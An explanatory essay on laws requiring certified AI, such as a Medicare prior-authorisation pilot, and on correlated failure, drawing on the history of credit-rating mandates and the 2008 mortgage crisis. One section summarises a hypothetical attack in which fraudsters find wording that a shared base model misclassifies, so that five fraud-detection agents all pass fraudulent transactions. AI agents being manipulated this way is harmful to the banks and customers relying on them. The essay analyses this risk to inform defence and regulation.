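# Regulatory mandates to use certified AI and the risk of correlated failure

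## What a certified-AI mandate is and how it can make errors coincide

A certified-AI mandate is a rule that requires an institution to check its decisions with an AI system approved by a public authority, or rewards it for doing so. Medicare, the US federal insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing something close to this in six states. In the pilot, contracted AI companies handle prior authorisation for certain services, which is the review that decides whether the insurer will cover care before a patient receives it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health-policy research group, describes the pilot. A hospital that wants Medicare to pay for one of these services does not choose the software that reviews its request. If that software misreads some type of case, it will do so for every hospital that submits one.

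A certified-AI mandate can make decisions safer, because the approved system errs less often than whatever it replaced, but also more dangerous, because its errors occur everywhere at once. The system may make fewer mistakes in an average year and still make a bad year much worse.

### Orders, payments, protections and relief

Mandates to use certified AI take four forms. The strictest is a direct order to use the tool, and Britain's communications regulator has a power of this kind over online platforms. A rule can also make using the tool a condition of payment, as the Medicare pilot roughly does. Or it can offer legal protection, so that a doctor or bank that followed the approved system has a defence if sued. The mildest form reduces the regulatory burden on users of the approved system, who file fewer reports, face fewer inspections or are exempt from some other requirement. US financial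 law used several of these methods for decades to give legal force to credit ratings.

The last two forms are less developed in American health care. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a newsletter on state and federal legislation, states had introduced about twenty bills on liability for AI tools in 2026 and had passed none by the middle of the year. One of these bills would have increased liability by widening medical malpractice to cover excessive reliance on AI. Relief from regulation has gone a little further. Utah and Texas run "sandboxes", programmes that relax existing rules for AI companies that accept state supervision. Texas has had no publicly reported activity in its sandbox. Utah has signed agreements with a company that renews prescriptions by AI and with an AI psychiatry company, and the state's medical licensing board has called for the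 immediate suspension of the prescription pilot. A sandbox is not a certificate, but it relies on the same inducement of easier treatment for those who take part.

A public authority can approve either an AI product or the organisation that assesses AI products. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a medical board to license AI systems in tiers, according to their autonomy and clinical function, and contemplated insurance payment for the licensed systems' services. Manatt Health expected neither bill to advance. Connecticut chose to approve assessors, with a pilot for up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that will assess AI models. A draft before the Virginia General Assembly would have required each applicant for that role to state which risks it meant to verify. A shared error can start in an approved product's own judgement, or in an approved assessor's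 test, which can miss the same defect in many different products.

### Laws that point the other way

Rules that compel the use of AI are still uncommon, and most legislation on AI in US health insurance limits its use. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) list the same seven states that passed laws in 2026 to prevent an algorithm from making the final decision: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Seven is probably a minimum, since Manatt Health's tally includes Minnesota, which is on neither list. The Illinois law differs slightly from the others because it concerns "downcoding", where an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Other states had passed such laws earlier, including California, whose 2024 statute reserves final decisions on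 medical necessity for licensed clinicians, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). RISE Health counts more than a dozen states in total.

The statutes permit the software. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets insurers use algorithms to process and approve requests, but algorithms "may not be used without human review to deny care" on grounds of medical necessity. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) allows the use of AI in decisions if it is not the sole basis of a denial and does not supersede the judgement of the clinical peer, the professional who reviews the case. Iowa allows AI to do the initial review.

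A clinician at each insurer must review denials and can catch a shared tendency to refuse some treatment wrongly. Washington requires no such review of approvals, so a shared tendency to approve a useless treatment can go unchecked. Putting denials first makes sense for patients, but it only partly protects against correlated failure, meaning harm in many institutions at once because they shared an error, an outage or a weakness. Legislators seem not to have had that danger in mind. In the findings attached to its law, the Colorado General Assembly argued that AI cannot comprehend grief, trauma or disability, and that accountable clinicians should therefore make coverage decisions, especially denials. That argument is about the individual patient, and it would still hold if every insurer used different software.

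A human reviewer stops a shared error only by judging the case independently. A reviewer who defers to the tool approves the error. Some of the drafters anticipated this problem. Washington requires the clinician to weigh the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history, and Utah, according to Becker's Payer Issues, requires independent medical judgement from anyone who reviews a denial. The laws also cover fewer people than their number suggests, because most workers with employer coverage belong to self-funded plans, which, KFF notes, federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

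### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that 100 institutions each face one decision of the same kind and that each gets it wrong with probability 5%. The expected number of errors is 5. It is 5 whether the institutions err separately or all together, so a regulator who watches only the average error rate will see nothing when a mandate ties them to one system. What changes is the spread around the average. The variance of the number of errors is

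N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

N is the number of institutions, p is the probability that any one of them errs, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. When r is 0, one institution's error carries no information about another's, and when r is 1, they always err together. The formula follows from counting an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0. A single institution's result then has variance p(1 − p), so N institutions contribute N p(1 − p). Each institution also pairs with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds a covariance of r p(1 − p), which gives the second term in the bracket.

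With 100 institutions and a 5% error rate, the part in front of the bracket is 4.75. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 2.2 when errors are independent, 7.2 at a correlation of just 0.1, 15.5 at 0.5 and 21.8 at 1. When errors are independent, more than ten institutions err in only about one round in 87. At a correlation of 1, all 100 institutions err together in one round in twenty, and none err in the other rounds.

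Adding more institutions does not solve this problem. As the number of institutions N grows, the variance of the share in error approaches r p(1 − p), whereas it would approach zero if errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the share never falls below 15.4 percentage points, however many banks there are. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar result for fleets of AI agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers base their products. They show that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, has a floor that holds however large the fleet becomes.

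Correlation makes errors more harmful when total harm grows faster than the number of errors. If a hundred insurers each wrongly refuse one scan in twenty, they do much the same damage whichever weeks the refusals fall in. But a banking system may be able to absorb five bad lenders in the same month and not a hundred.

Some critics think the general worry about relying on one algorithm is overdone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the case in which all decisions of one kind come from a single algorithm. They warn against trusting the analogy, drawn by others, to planting one crop everywhere and risking the whole harvest. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, for example, ten people will go without work whether the employers share one algorithm or use ninety. Sharing an algorithm changes who the ten are, but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan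 add that bias is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking.

The first argument is sound when the number of places is fixed. It does not apply to the decisions that most concern a regulator, such as whether a loan is safe or a treatment is necessary, because the number of right answers is not fixed in advance, so all 100 institutions can approve the bad loan. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that when firms hire everyone above a fixed score, the number of people left out depends on whether the firms share an algorithm.

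Correlation does similar damage when several checkers examine the same decision. If three independent checkers each miss 5% of errors, 1 error in 8,000 gets past all three. If the three are identical, 1 in 20 does, the same as with a single checker. Even partial correlation removes most of the benefit. Two checkers both miss 1 error in 400 if they are independent, but about 1 in 38 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

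A convenient summary is the effective number of checks, the number of independent checkers that would be as reliable as the correlated ones actually in use:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of checkers and r the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. No quantity of further checkers can lift the figure above 1/r, which in this case is 2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models and found it worth about 2.2 independent votes; for a different panel of ten, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports about 3.5. The formula measures the reliability of the panel's average vote. It does not give the chance that all the checkers miss the same error, which also depends on how errors cluster in threes and fours.

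Even without a mandate, r would probably be above zero, because doctors read the same textbooks, loan officers go through the same training, and some cases are hard for everyone. A fair comparison looks at the correlation with and without the mandate, and at how the approved system changes p. A system that cuts the error rate from 5% to 1% but makes all institutions err at the same time still produces fewer errors in total. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a simultaneous failure does.

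### Misjudgement, outage and manipulation

Institutions that depend on the same system can fail together in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

A shared misjudgement is the hardest error to notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender that begins using its credit model on a new segment of customers. The model still scores every application on time and the availability monitors show no problem, but its decisions grow steadily less accurate for the new customers. If fifty lenders rent that model and their customers change in the same way, all fifty lose accuracy together, and none can discover the fault by comparing its decisions with the others', because they all look alike.

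An outage is obvious within minutes because everyone who relies on the system has to stop. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats dependence on a few cloud and model providers, a single point of failure, as a separate risk from AI agents that behave alike. Certification may help little with outages. Shelby's central argument is that an AI system can be accurate, fair, documented and overseen and still be a severe liability if the firm has no substitute when its provider goes down. Certificates usually cover the quality of the system, not whether the service can continue without it. The remedy is a rehearsed fallback, but if a rule recognises only the approved system, it is unclear whether a decision made by the fallback counts.

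Manipulation differs from both because somebody is looking for the error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The 5% in the earlier arithmetic is misleading here because it is an average over ordinary cases, and an attacker does not submit ordinary cases. A trick that works against a mandated system also works at every institution under the mandate, so attackers have reason to put far more effort into finding it than into finding one that works at a single bank.

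### What a mandate adds to an ordinary concentrated market

A mandate is rarely the origin of a monoculture, because institutions tend to adopt the same tools without one. In a survey by US insurance regulators that KFF cites, 84% of 93 insurers already used AI or machine learning for some task. Reid and colleagues describe agents built on a common base model as the status quo, because making them different costs money and gives up the benefits of standardisation. Shelby adds that when a sector builds on the same few models, a firm on its own can neither see the shared dependency nor remove it with its own controls.

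A mandate makes it harder for a hospital to abandon faulty software. In an ordinary market, a hospital that catches its software in a serious mistake can switch to a rival, which warns other hospitals and gives the supplier a reason to fix the fault. Under a mandate, the hospital may switch only to another product on the approved list, the set of products whose output satisfies the rule. If it leaves the list, it faces a penalty that depends on the form of the mandate: a breach of the law under a direct order, lost revenue where payment depends on the tool, a lost defence in court, or extra paperwork where the mandate only lightens a burden. If the penalty exceeds what the hospital expects to lose from the tool's mistakes, it will keep using an approved product even when it has good grounds to think the product is wrong, and every other hospital makes the same calculation.

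An institution could keep the approved system for compliance and run a second one for its own judgement, but it would have to pay for both. Legal protection also discourages this, because a doctor who overrides the approved system and turns out to be wrong loses the defence of having followed it.

A longer list of certified products makes it easier to switch away from any one of them, but it makes errors less correlated only if the products really differ. Reid and colleagues note that even models from different developers often share architecture, training data and optimisation methods. If an authority approves ten products built on one base model, institutions can choose among ten suppliers, but all ten products share the errors that come from the base model.

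## How US law came to require credit ratings

The longest American experience with an approved list comes from finance. From 1936, whether a US bank could buy a bond depended on a letter grade from a private rating agency. This grade, called a credit rating, is the agency's opinion, on a given date, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D. Debt rated BBB− or above (Baa3 on the scale used by Moody's, one of the largest agencies) is "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk".

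The credit rating business is older than the rules that require ratings. *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* (Mollengarden, 2018) traces it to Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant who kept meticulous records of his firm's debtors and in 1841 founded an agency to report on the creditworthiness of others. John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors in printed manuals. Investors didn't have to buy the manuals, so they presumably found them useful. *Understanding Rating Addiction* (Flandreau and Sławatyniec, 2013) found that US courts also relied increasingly on ratings before 1930, as a standard of prudent investment.

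### The bank rules of the 1930s

Regulators began using credit ratings after the crash of 1929. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces this history from 1930, when an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a way to reduce a bank's whole bond portfolio to one number, using the ratings as weights. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal rule. A bank could carry a bond rated BBB or higher in its accounts at the price it had paid, but had to write off part of the value of any bond rated lower. Several states copied the rule.

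On 15 February 1936 the Comptroller, who had previously penalised low grades, banned banks from buying securities that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". The ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of those words, and in doubtful cases required the support of at least two manuals. According to Partnoy, more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, puts the share at roughly 45% for bonds on the New York Stock Exchange.

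Bankers objected that the ruling favoured large companies over sound ones and would lead banks to think a well-rated bond was safe to hold, when ratings described only past performance. The Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation of judgement to private agencies "unprecedented in our history". The Comptroller replied in May that bank directors remained responsible for their investments and that checking a rating was not enough to meet that responsibility. Directors could still use their own judgement to refuse a bond above the line, but not to justify buying one below it, however good their reasons for thinking the agencies wrong. Two years later Gilbert Harold, a writer on bond ratings, called it common knowledge that a bond below BBB could almost never be sold to a bank.

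Before the ruling, agencies graded bonds that were already on the market. The ruling meant that an issuer, the company or government selling the bond, needed a grade beforehand, because the banks could not buy the bond without one.

Regulators had understandable reasons for relying on ratings. Ratings were easy to use because the agencies had already graded the bonds and an examiner needed only to look them up. Two banks with the same bond got the same grade. Banks had an incentive to overstate the quality of their holdings, but they could not easily alter a grade in a published manual. In *Ratings Performance Regulation and the Great Depression*, Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer examined the agencies' record on foreign government debt and concluded that better forecasting cannot explain the agencies' new role. They point instead to a belief that the agencies, unlike other financial firms,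 had no conflicts of interest. That belief was reasonable in the 1930s, because the agencies' customers were investors.

### What a grade was worth to an institution

Little changed between 1940 and the early 1970s. In 1975, after a run of credit crises, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, rewrote its net capital rule for broker-dealers. These firms trade securities for themselves and their customers, and the rule requires them to hold enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. When a firm measures those assets, it deducts a percentage of each security's market value, called a haircut, in case the price falls. The 1975 version set a smaller haircut for investment-grade debt because, as the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) explains, such debt was typically easier to sell and steadier in price. Only ratings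 from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, counted.

Insurance regulators used a finer scale. Their national association sorts bonds into six classes, which in the 1990s followed the NRSRO grades directly, and each class carried its own capital requirement. These are the factors that Partnoy gives, applied to a holding of $100 million:

| Rating | Class | Capital the insurer must set aside |
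|---|---|---|
| A− and above | 1 | $0.3 million |
| BBB− to BBB+ | 2 | $1 million |
| BB− to BB+ | 3 | $2 million |
| B− to B+ | 4 | $4.5 million |
| C to CCC+ | 5 | $10 million |
| In or near default | 6 | $30 million |

The insurer needed twice as much capital to hold a bond rated BB+ as one rated BBB−, a difference of one notch. It needed the additional million dollars even if it believed, perhaps correctly, that the two bonds were equally safe.

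From 1991 the SEC barred money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, from putting more than 5% of their assets into second-tier commercial paper, which is short-term company debt with less than the top rating. Partnoy cites a Federal Reserve study by Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, which found that the funds' holdings of this debt fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million at the end of 1991. Over part of that period, the extra interest that second-tier borrowers paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points. Part of the decline in holdings came before the SEC proposed the rule. They had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, because several companies had defaulted and investors were nervous. Still, the funds ended far below the 5% limit. They seem to have treated it as a ban, partly, Partnoy suggests, for fear of bad publicity.

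As a safeguard, the money fund rule also required a fund's adviser to determine independently that each security carried minimal credit risk, so the rating was a minimum and not a substitute for judgement. In many cases the rule required two ratings. The second may have added little protection, since Partnoy puts the correlation between the grades of Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) at about 97%, and agencies that nearly always agree will seldom catch each other's mistakes. The correlation does not show that the two agencies made the same mistakes, because two perfectly accurate agencies would agree even more closely.

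Ratings spread well beyond these rules. Congress wrote ratings into a 1984 law on mortgage securities and a 1989 law on what savings institutions could own. Pension regulators used them, and the Department of Education used them to judge whether colleges were financially fit for federal student aid. According to a count from congressional hearings in 2005, cited by Bradshaw, 8 federal statutes, 47 federal rules and 100 state laws referred to ratings. A rating agency that misjudged some type of bond would therefore misstate its risk for banks, insurers, brokers and funds at the same time, even though each regulator who wrote the rules had made a sensible choice.

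### Recognition without much supervision

The 1936 ruling had named no agencies, but the 1975 rule created an approved list. For decades, no regulation defined which agencies belonged on it. SEC staff first accepted S&P, Moody's and Fitch because their ratings were in national use. Any other agency had to ask for a "no-action letter", in which the staff promised not to recommend enforcement against broker-dealers who relied on its ratings. Four more agencies obtained one between 1982 and 1991, but all four then merged with or sold themselves to other recognised firms. By the SEC's 2003 report, only the original three remained on the list.

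The staff reviewed each applicant's finances, staffing, procedures and independence from the companies it rated, but gave the most weight to whether the main users of ratings already considered it credible. This put new agencies at a disadvantage, because investors who needed a rating for legal purposes had little use for one without legal force, and an agency without those customers struggled to become nationally recognised.

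Once on the list, an agency faced little formal oversight. In 1994 the SEC asked whether it should supervise the agencies more closely. Most of those who replied opposed it, several because they thought the market already kept the agencies honest. In 1997 the SEC proposed to define "NRSRO" and set up an application process, but it did not act on the proposal. The agencies rated Enron, an energy company, as a good credit risk until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Senate investigators found that the agencies had shown a disappointing lack of diligence. They added that little would hold the agencies to account next time, because oversight was weak and the agencies had legal protections against liability.

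Congress responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which replaced the staff letters with formal registration and gave the SEC power to examine the agencies. Under the Act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a new applicant must produce statements from at least ten large institutional investors that have used its ratings for three years or more. Agencies that already held a no-action letter are exempt from this requirement. Within 90 days, the SEC must either register the applicant or begin proceedings that could end in refusal. The Act let in some new agencies, and there were ten NRSROs by March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch still took 91% of the revenue.

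The Act also forbids the SEC and the states to regulate "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. This was presumably meant to protect the agencies from political pressure, which is a respectable aim. (Partnoy recounts that in the late 1980s Moody's left New York State's top rating in place after an hour's meeting with the governor.) But ratings had legal consequences across the financial system, and the SEC, which admitted agencies to the list, could not tell an agency that its method was wrong.

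### From investors paying to issuers paying

Around 1970 the agencies stopped relying on investors for their income and began to charge the issuers whose bonds they rated. Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, suggests in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2002) that the main reason was the photocopier, because once copying was cheap, many investors could read a manual that only one had bought. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 also made investors anxious about credit, which made issuers more willing to pay for a rating. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* gives the law a larger role, arguing that the agencies charged issuers because a rating now determined who could legally buy their bonds.

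The dates fit neither explanation perfectly. The bank rules had been in force for more than thirty years by then, so they cannot explain the timing of the change, and the NRSRO label came only afterwards. But the rules did make issuers more willing to pay. White (2007) explains in *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry* that banks and insurers had to heed the ratings, so issuers had to obtain them to sell to those buyers.

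Smith and Walter, in *Rating Agencies*, found that the agencies earned virtually all their revenue from issuers' fees, and doubted that any other arrangement could work commercially when ratings are public. They may be right, but relying on these fees took away most of the independence that had made the agencies attractive to regulators in the 1930s, even as the number of rules that depended on it grew.

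### Information or licence

The traditional view is that issuers pay for ratings to gain credibility. An agency with a good record can persuade investors that a bond is sound, so the issuer borrows more cheaply, and the agency guards its record because careless grades would ruin its business. Partnoy argues that regulation breaks this link between an agency's record and its business. Once a rule attaches advantages to a high grade, the agency also sells a "regulatory licence", a legal benefit that the issuer receives whatever information the grade contains.

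Partnoy illustrates the point with a fictional meat inspector. Shoppers trust the inspector's grades only as long as they are accurate, so the inspector is careful. The government then orders everyone to buy only Grade A meat and lets a few approved inspectors award the grade. Shoppers must now buy stamped meat even if they no longer trust the stamp, and an inspector can pass meat bulked out with fat and filler as long as the government does not withdraw its approval. Because few inspectors are approved, each can also charge more. Partnoy proposed removing credit ratings from the rules, which Congress ordered in 2010.

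There is decent evidence that ratings still carried information. Investors bought them before any rule required it. Cantor and Packer's *The credit rating industry* (1994) found that ratings ranked borrowers accurately by their risk of default, although the meaning of a given letter varied over time and between agencies. Partnoy replies that agencies often kept their records accurate by downgrading borrowers after the bad news was out. The question is hard to settle partly because a rating can be both informative and a regulatory licence. If highly rated companies borrow cheaply, that may be because they are safe or because the law favours their bonds, and ordinary comparisons cannot separate the two.

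*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) examines a case that comes close to separating the effect of a rating's information from the effect of its legal force. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS was already rating companies that the three recognised agencies also rated, so investors had its opinions before the decision. Recognition changed the legal force of those opinions. If investors cared only about information, bond yields (the returns that investors demand) should not have changed.

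After DBRS gained recognition, companies' bond yields moved in the direction of their DBRS rating relative to their other ratings. A DBRS rating one notch higher was associated with a 39-basis-point fall in borrowing costs, or nearly $2 million a year on $500 million of debt. The effect came from companies that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did, and it was larger near the investment-grade line.

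The licence explanation fits the lopsided result better than the idea that recognition mattered because it told investors the SEC had reviewed DBRS and found it credible. Many rules asked for a sufficient grade from at least one recognised agency, so an extra good rating could help a company, while an extra bad one often made no difference. If recognition had worked by making DBRS more credible, investors should also have taken its low grades more seriously, and the companies that received them should have paid more to borrow. The study shows that legal force had a large value of its own, but it does not show that ratings lacked information. Because it concerns one agency's arrival as a fourth opinion, it also cannot measure the value of the licences that Moody's or S&P sold.

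### When an agency stops looking

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) uses a mathematical model to study how an agency's work changes when a licence is worth money. In the model, issuers pay the agency, which must decide whether to spend money investigating them. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, illustrates the idea.

Suppose that 100 issuers want a high rating, that half of them are sound, and that investigating costs the agency $0.50 per issuer. An issuer will pay $2 for a rating that only sound issuers can get, and nothing for one that everybody gets. An agency that investigates all 100 collects $100 from the sound half and spends $50, for a profit of $50. If it gives everyone a high rating without investigating, it earns nothing, so it has a financial reason to be honest even though the issuers are its customers.

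Now let a rule add an advantage worth *a* dollars to every highly rated bond. The agency's profit is

50(2 + *a*) − 50 = 50 + 50*a* if it investigates, and 100*a* if it does not.

When *a* is $0.50, the agency still earns more by investigating ($75) than by giving everyone a high rating without looking ($50). When *a* is above $1, it earns more by not investigating. At $1.50, for example, it earns $125 if it investigates and $150 if it doesn't.

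The full model has the same kind of threshold. Opp and colleagues show that if the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and sells inflated ratings. Below that point, the advantage can raise or lower quality, but it always increases the number of highly rated securities. A modest legal privilege therefore does not necessarily ruin a verifier's work and might even improve it.

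Investors in the model know that the inflated ratings are uninformative and buy the bonds for the regulatory relief, so the agency has no reputation to lose by inflating its ratings. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, described much the same thing to regulators in 1995. When an agency lowers its standards for bonds that insurers want to hold, McGuire said, the agency and the banker collect their fees, the issuer sells its debt and the insurer avoids the capital charge, and "the insurance companies know exactly what they are doing". This leaves people outside the bargain exposed, such as policyholders, along with the regulator who is counting on the rating.

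Approving more agencies would not obviously help. The advantage comes from the rule, so every approved agency has the same reason to relax its standards, and for the same types of security. Competition may even make matters worse. Cantor and Packer (1996) observed that regulators treated a given letter grade as equivalent whichever agency awarded it, although most agencies other than Moody's and S&P tended to grade higher. An issuer just short of the regulatory cutoff could look for a higher rating from another agency, and issuers of mortgage securities had a great deal to gain from one from 2004 to 2007.

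## How shared rating errors spread in the 2008 financial crisis

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from homeowners' mortgage payments. It also rated $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which held such bonds. These figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Most subprime mortgages ended up in securities with investment-grade ratings. Defaults rose sharply from 2006, and within about two years, securities that had carried the highest rating had cost some of the world's largest financial firms tens of billions of dollars.

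These firms had relied on the same few rating agencies and lost money at the same time. It is harder to say how far the ratings caused the crisis, or how far the law was responsible for the firms' reliance on them. The answers depend largely on how the securities worked.

### From home loans to AAA bonds

A lender that sells its mortgages can lend the money again. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the US government sponsors for this purpose, buy mortgages that meet their limits on loan size and borrower quality. Subprime mortgages, made to people with weak credit, fell outside those limits, so investment banks bought them and turned them into securities. Subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of that year's mortgages (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, *The Economics of Structured Finance*, 2009).

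The bank puts a large number of mortgages into a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and pays them from the borrowers' mortgage payments. If every bond were an equal share of the pool, each would be as risky as the average mortgage, so the bank makes some bonds safer by ranking them in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses. The mezzanine tranche above it loses money only once the junior tranche is worthless, and the senior tranche loses money only once both are worthless.

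Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The senior claim pays unless both bonds default, and the junior claim pays only if neither does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (10% of 10%) and the junior claim 19% of the time. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, so ranking the claims has not made it any safer than the bonds themselves.

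Between these extremes, the chance that the senior claim fails is

p² + r p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that each bond defaults and r is the correlation between the two defaults. With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. An agency that grades one company's bond needs to estimate only p. To grade the senior claim it also needs r, and the agencies had much less practice at that, because until recently most of their business had been grading borrowers one at a time.

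Pooling more bonds makes a larger share of the claims safe. With three such bonds and independent defaults, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. Banks used this method so widely that by mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 structured issues with the top rating, AAA. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

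### Repackaging the leftovers

Tranches rated below AAA were often hard to sell, despite their higher returns. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who recalled that nobody had wanted the BBB tranches and said, "So we created the investor." Banks did this by setting up CDOs, which bought tranches rated mainly BBB or A from many different mortgage securities, pooled them, and issued new tranches, most of them rated AAA.

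Extending the two-bond example shows how this was possible. The junior claim fails 19% of the time, which makes it riskier than the original bonds. Suppose a bank pools the junior claims from two separate pairs of bonds and again sells a senior and a junior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims do, which happens 3.6% of the time (19% of 19%) if the two pairs fail independently. It is then safer than the original bonds, even though it is made from claims that are riskier than those bonds. But if whatever ruins one pair also ruins the other, most of that safety disappears.

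The agencies accepted that pooling the BBB tranches of many mortgage securities made the whole much safer, because they thought the tranches were very unlikely to go bad together. But the loans behind the tranches came from similar places and years, and all of them depended on American house prices. When prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across all the regions where subprime loans were concentrated, whereas in the models, good loans in one region would offset losses in another.

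CDOs came to buy virtually all the BBB tranches of mortgage securities, and they also bought each other's lower-rated tranches. Kleros III, a CDO underwritten by UBS, sold at least half of its tranches below AAA to other CDOs, so some mortgages had been pooled and divided into tranches three times.

### What a small error does to a repackaged tranche

Coval and colleagues simulated this process with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which would give it a rating just below investment grade, and a bond that defaulted still paid back half its value. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. Each default cost the pool 0.5% of its value, so the mezzanine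 tranche started to lose money at the thirteenth default and was worthless at the twenty-fourth.

On these assumptions, the senior tranche, which is 88% of each pool, earns AAA, and the mezzanine tranche just reaches investment grade. The 40 mezzanine tranches then go into a CDO with the same three layers, and everything except the bottom 6% earns AAA. Losses would reach the AAA layers only if they exceeded the value of 2.4 of the 40 tranches, which is unlikely when losses in different pools are unrelated.

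The ratings change when one of the assumptions turns out to be wrong. The table leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | As assumed | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| Original pool, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |
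| CDO, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B | C |

If the true chance of default is 7.5% instead of 5%, the underlying bonds stay in the BB range, so an agency that had rated them individually would have made only a small mistake. The same error lowers the CDO's mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB. At 10%, the mezzanine tranche loses half its expected payoff and no longer qualifies for any rating. The senior tranche is still AAA at 10% but falls to B at 12.5%, so its rating would have given investors little warning.

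Coval and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations to resemble typical deals in a general way, not to reproduce any actual market. If anything, the simulations understate the risk of mortgage CDOs, because they keep the correlation between different pools at zero throughout, while real pools of subprime mortgages depended on the same housing market.

The agencies' assumptions about that market were fragile too. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so they had little history to learn from. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Fitch's staff said the model would break down completely, and a 2% fall might damage tranches rated AA or AAA.

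In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, the type that held mortgage bonds, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 went from AAA to junk. An index of BBB mortgage tranches backed by loans from early 2007 fell from 98.35 cents on the dollar to roughly 5 by August 2008, and a CDO made of tranches like those had almost no chance of surviving.

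### Ratings more generous than the model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested whether the rating errors were honest mistakes in a difficult calculation. They used one large agency's own data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's model allowed to be AAA with the share that actually received that rating.

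The actual AAA share was larger than the model's in 84% of the cases in which the two differed, and on average the difference was an extra 12.1% of the deal. The increase was largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs that scored worst on the model, the model allowed 42.6% to be AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. In the fifth that scored best, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs of very different quality had AAA tranches of similar size.

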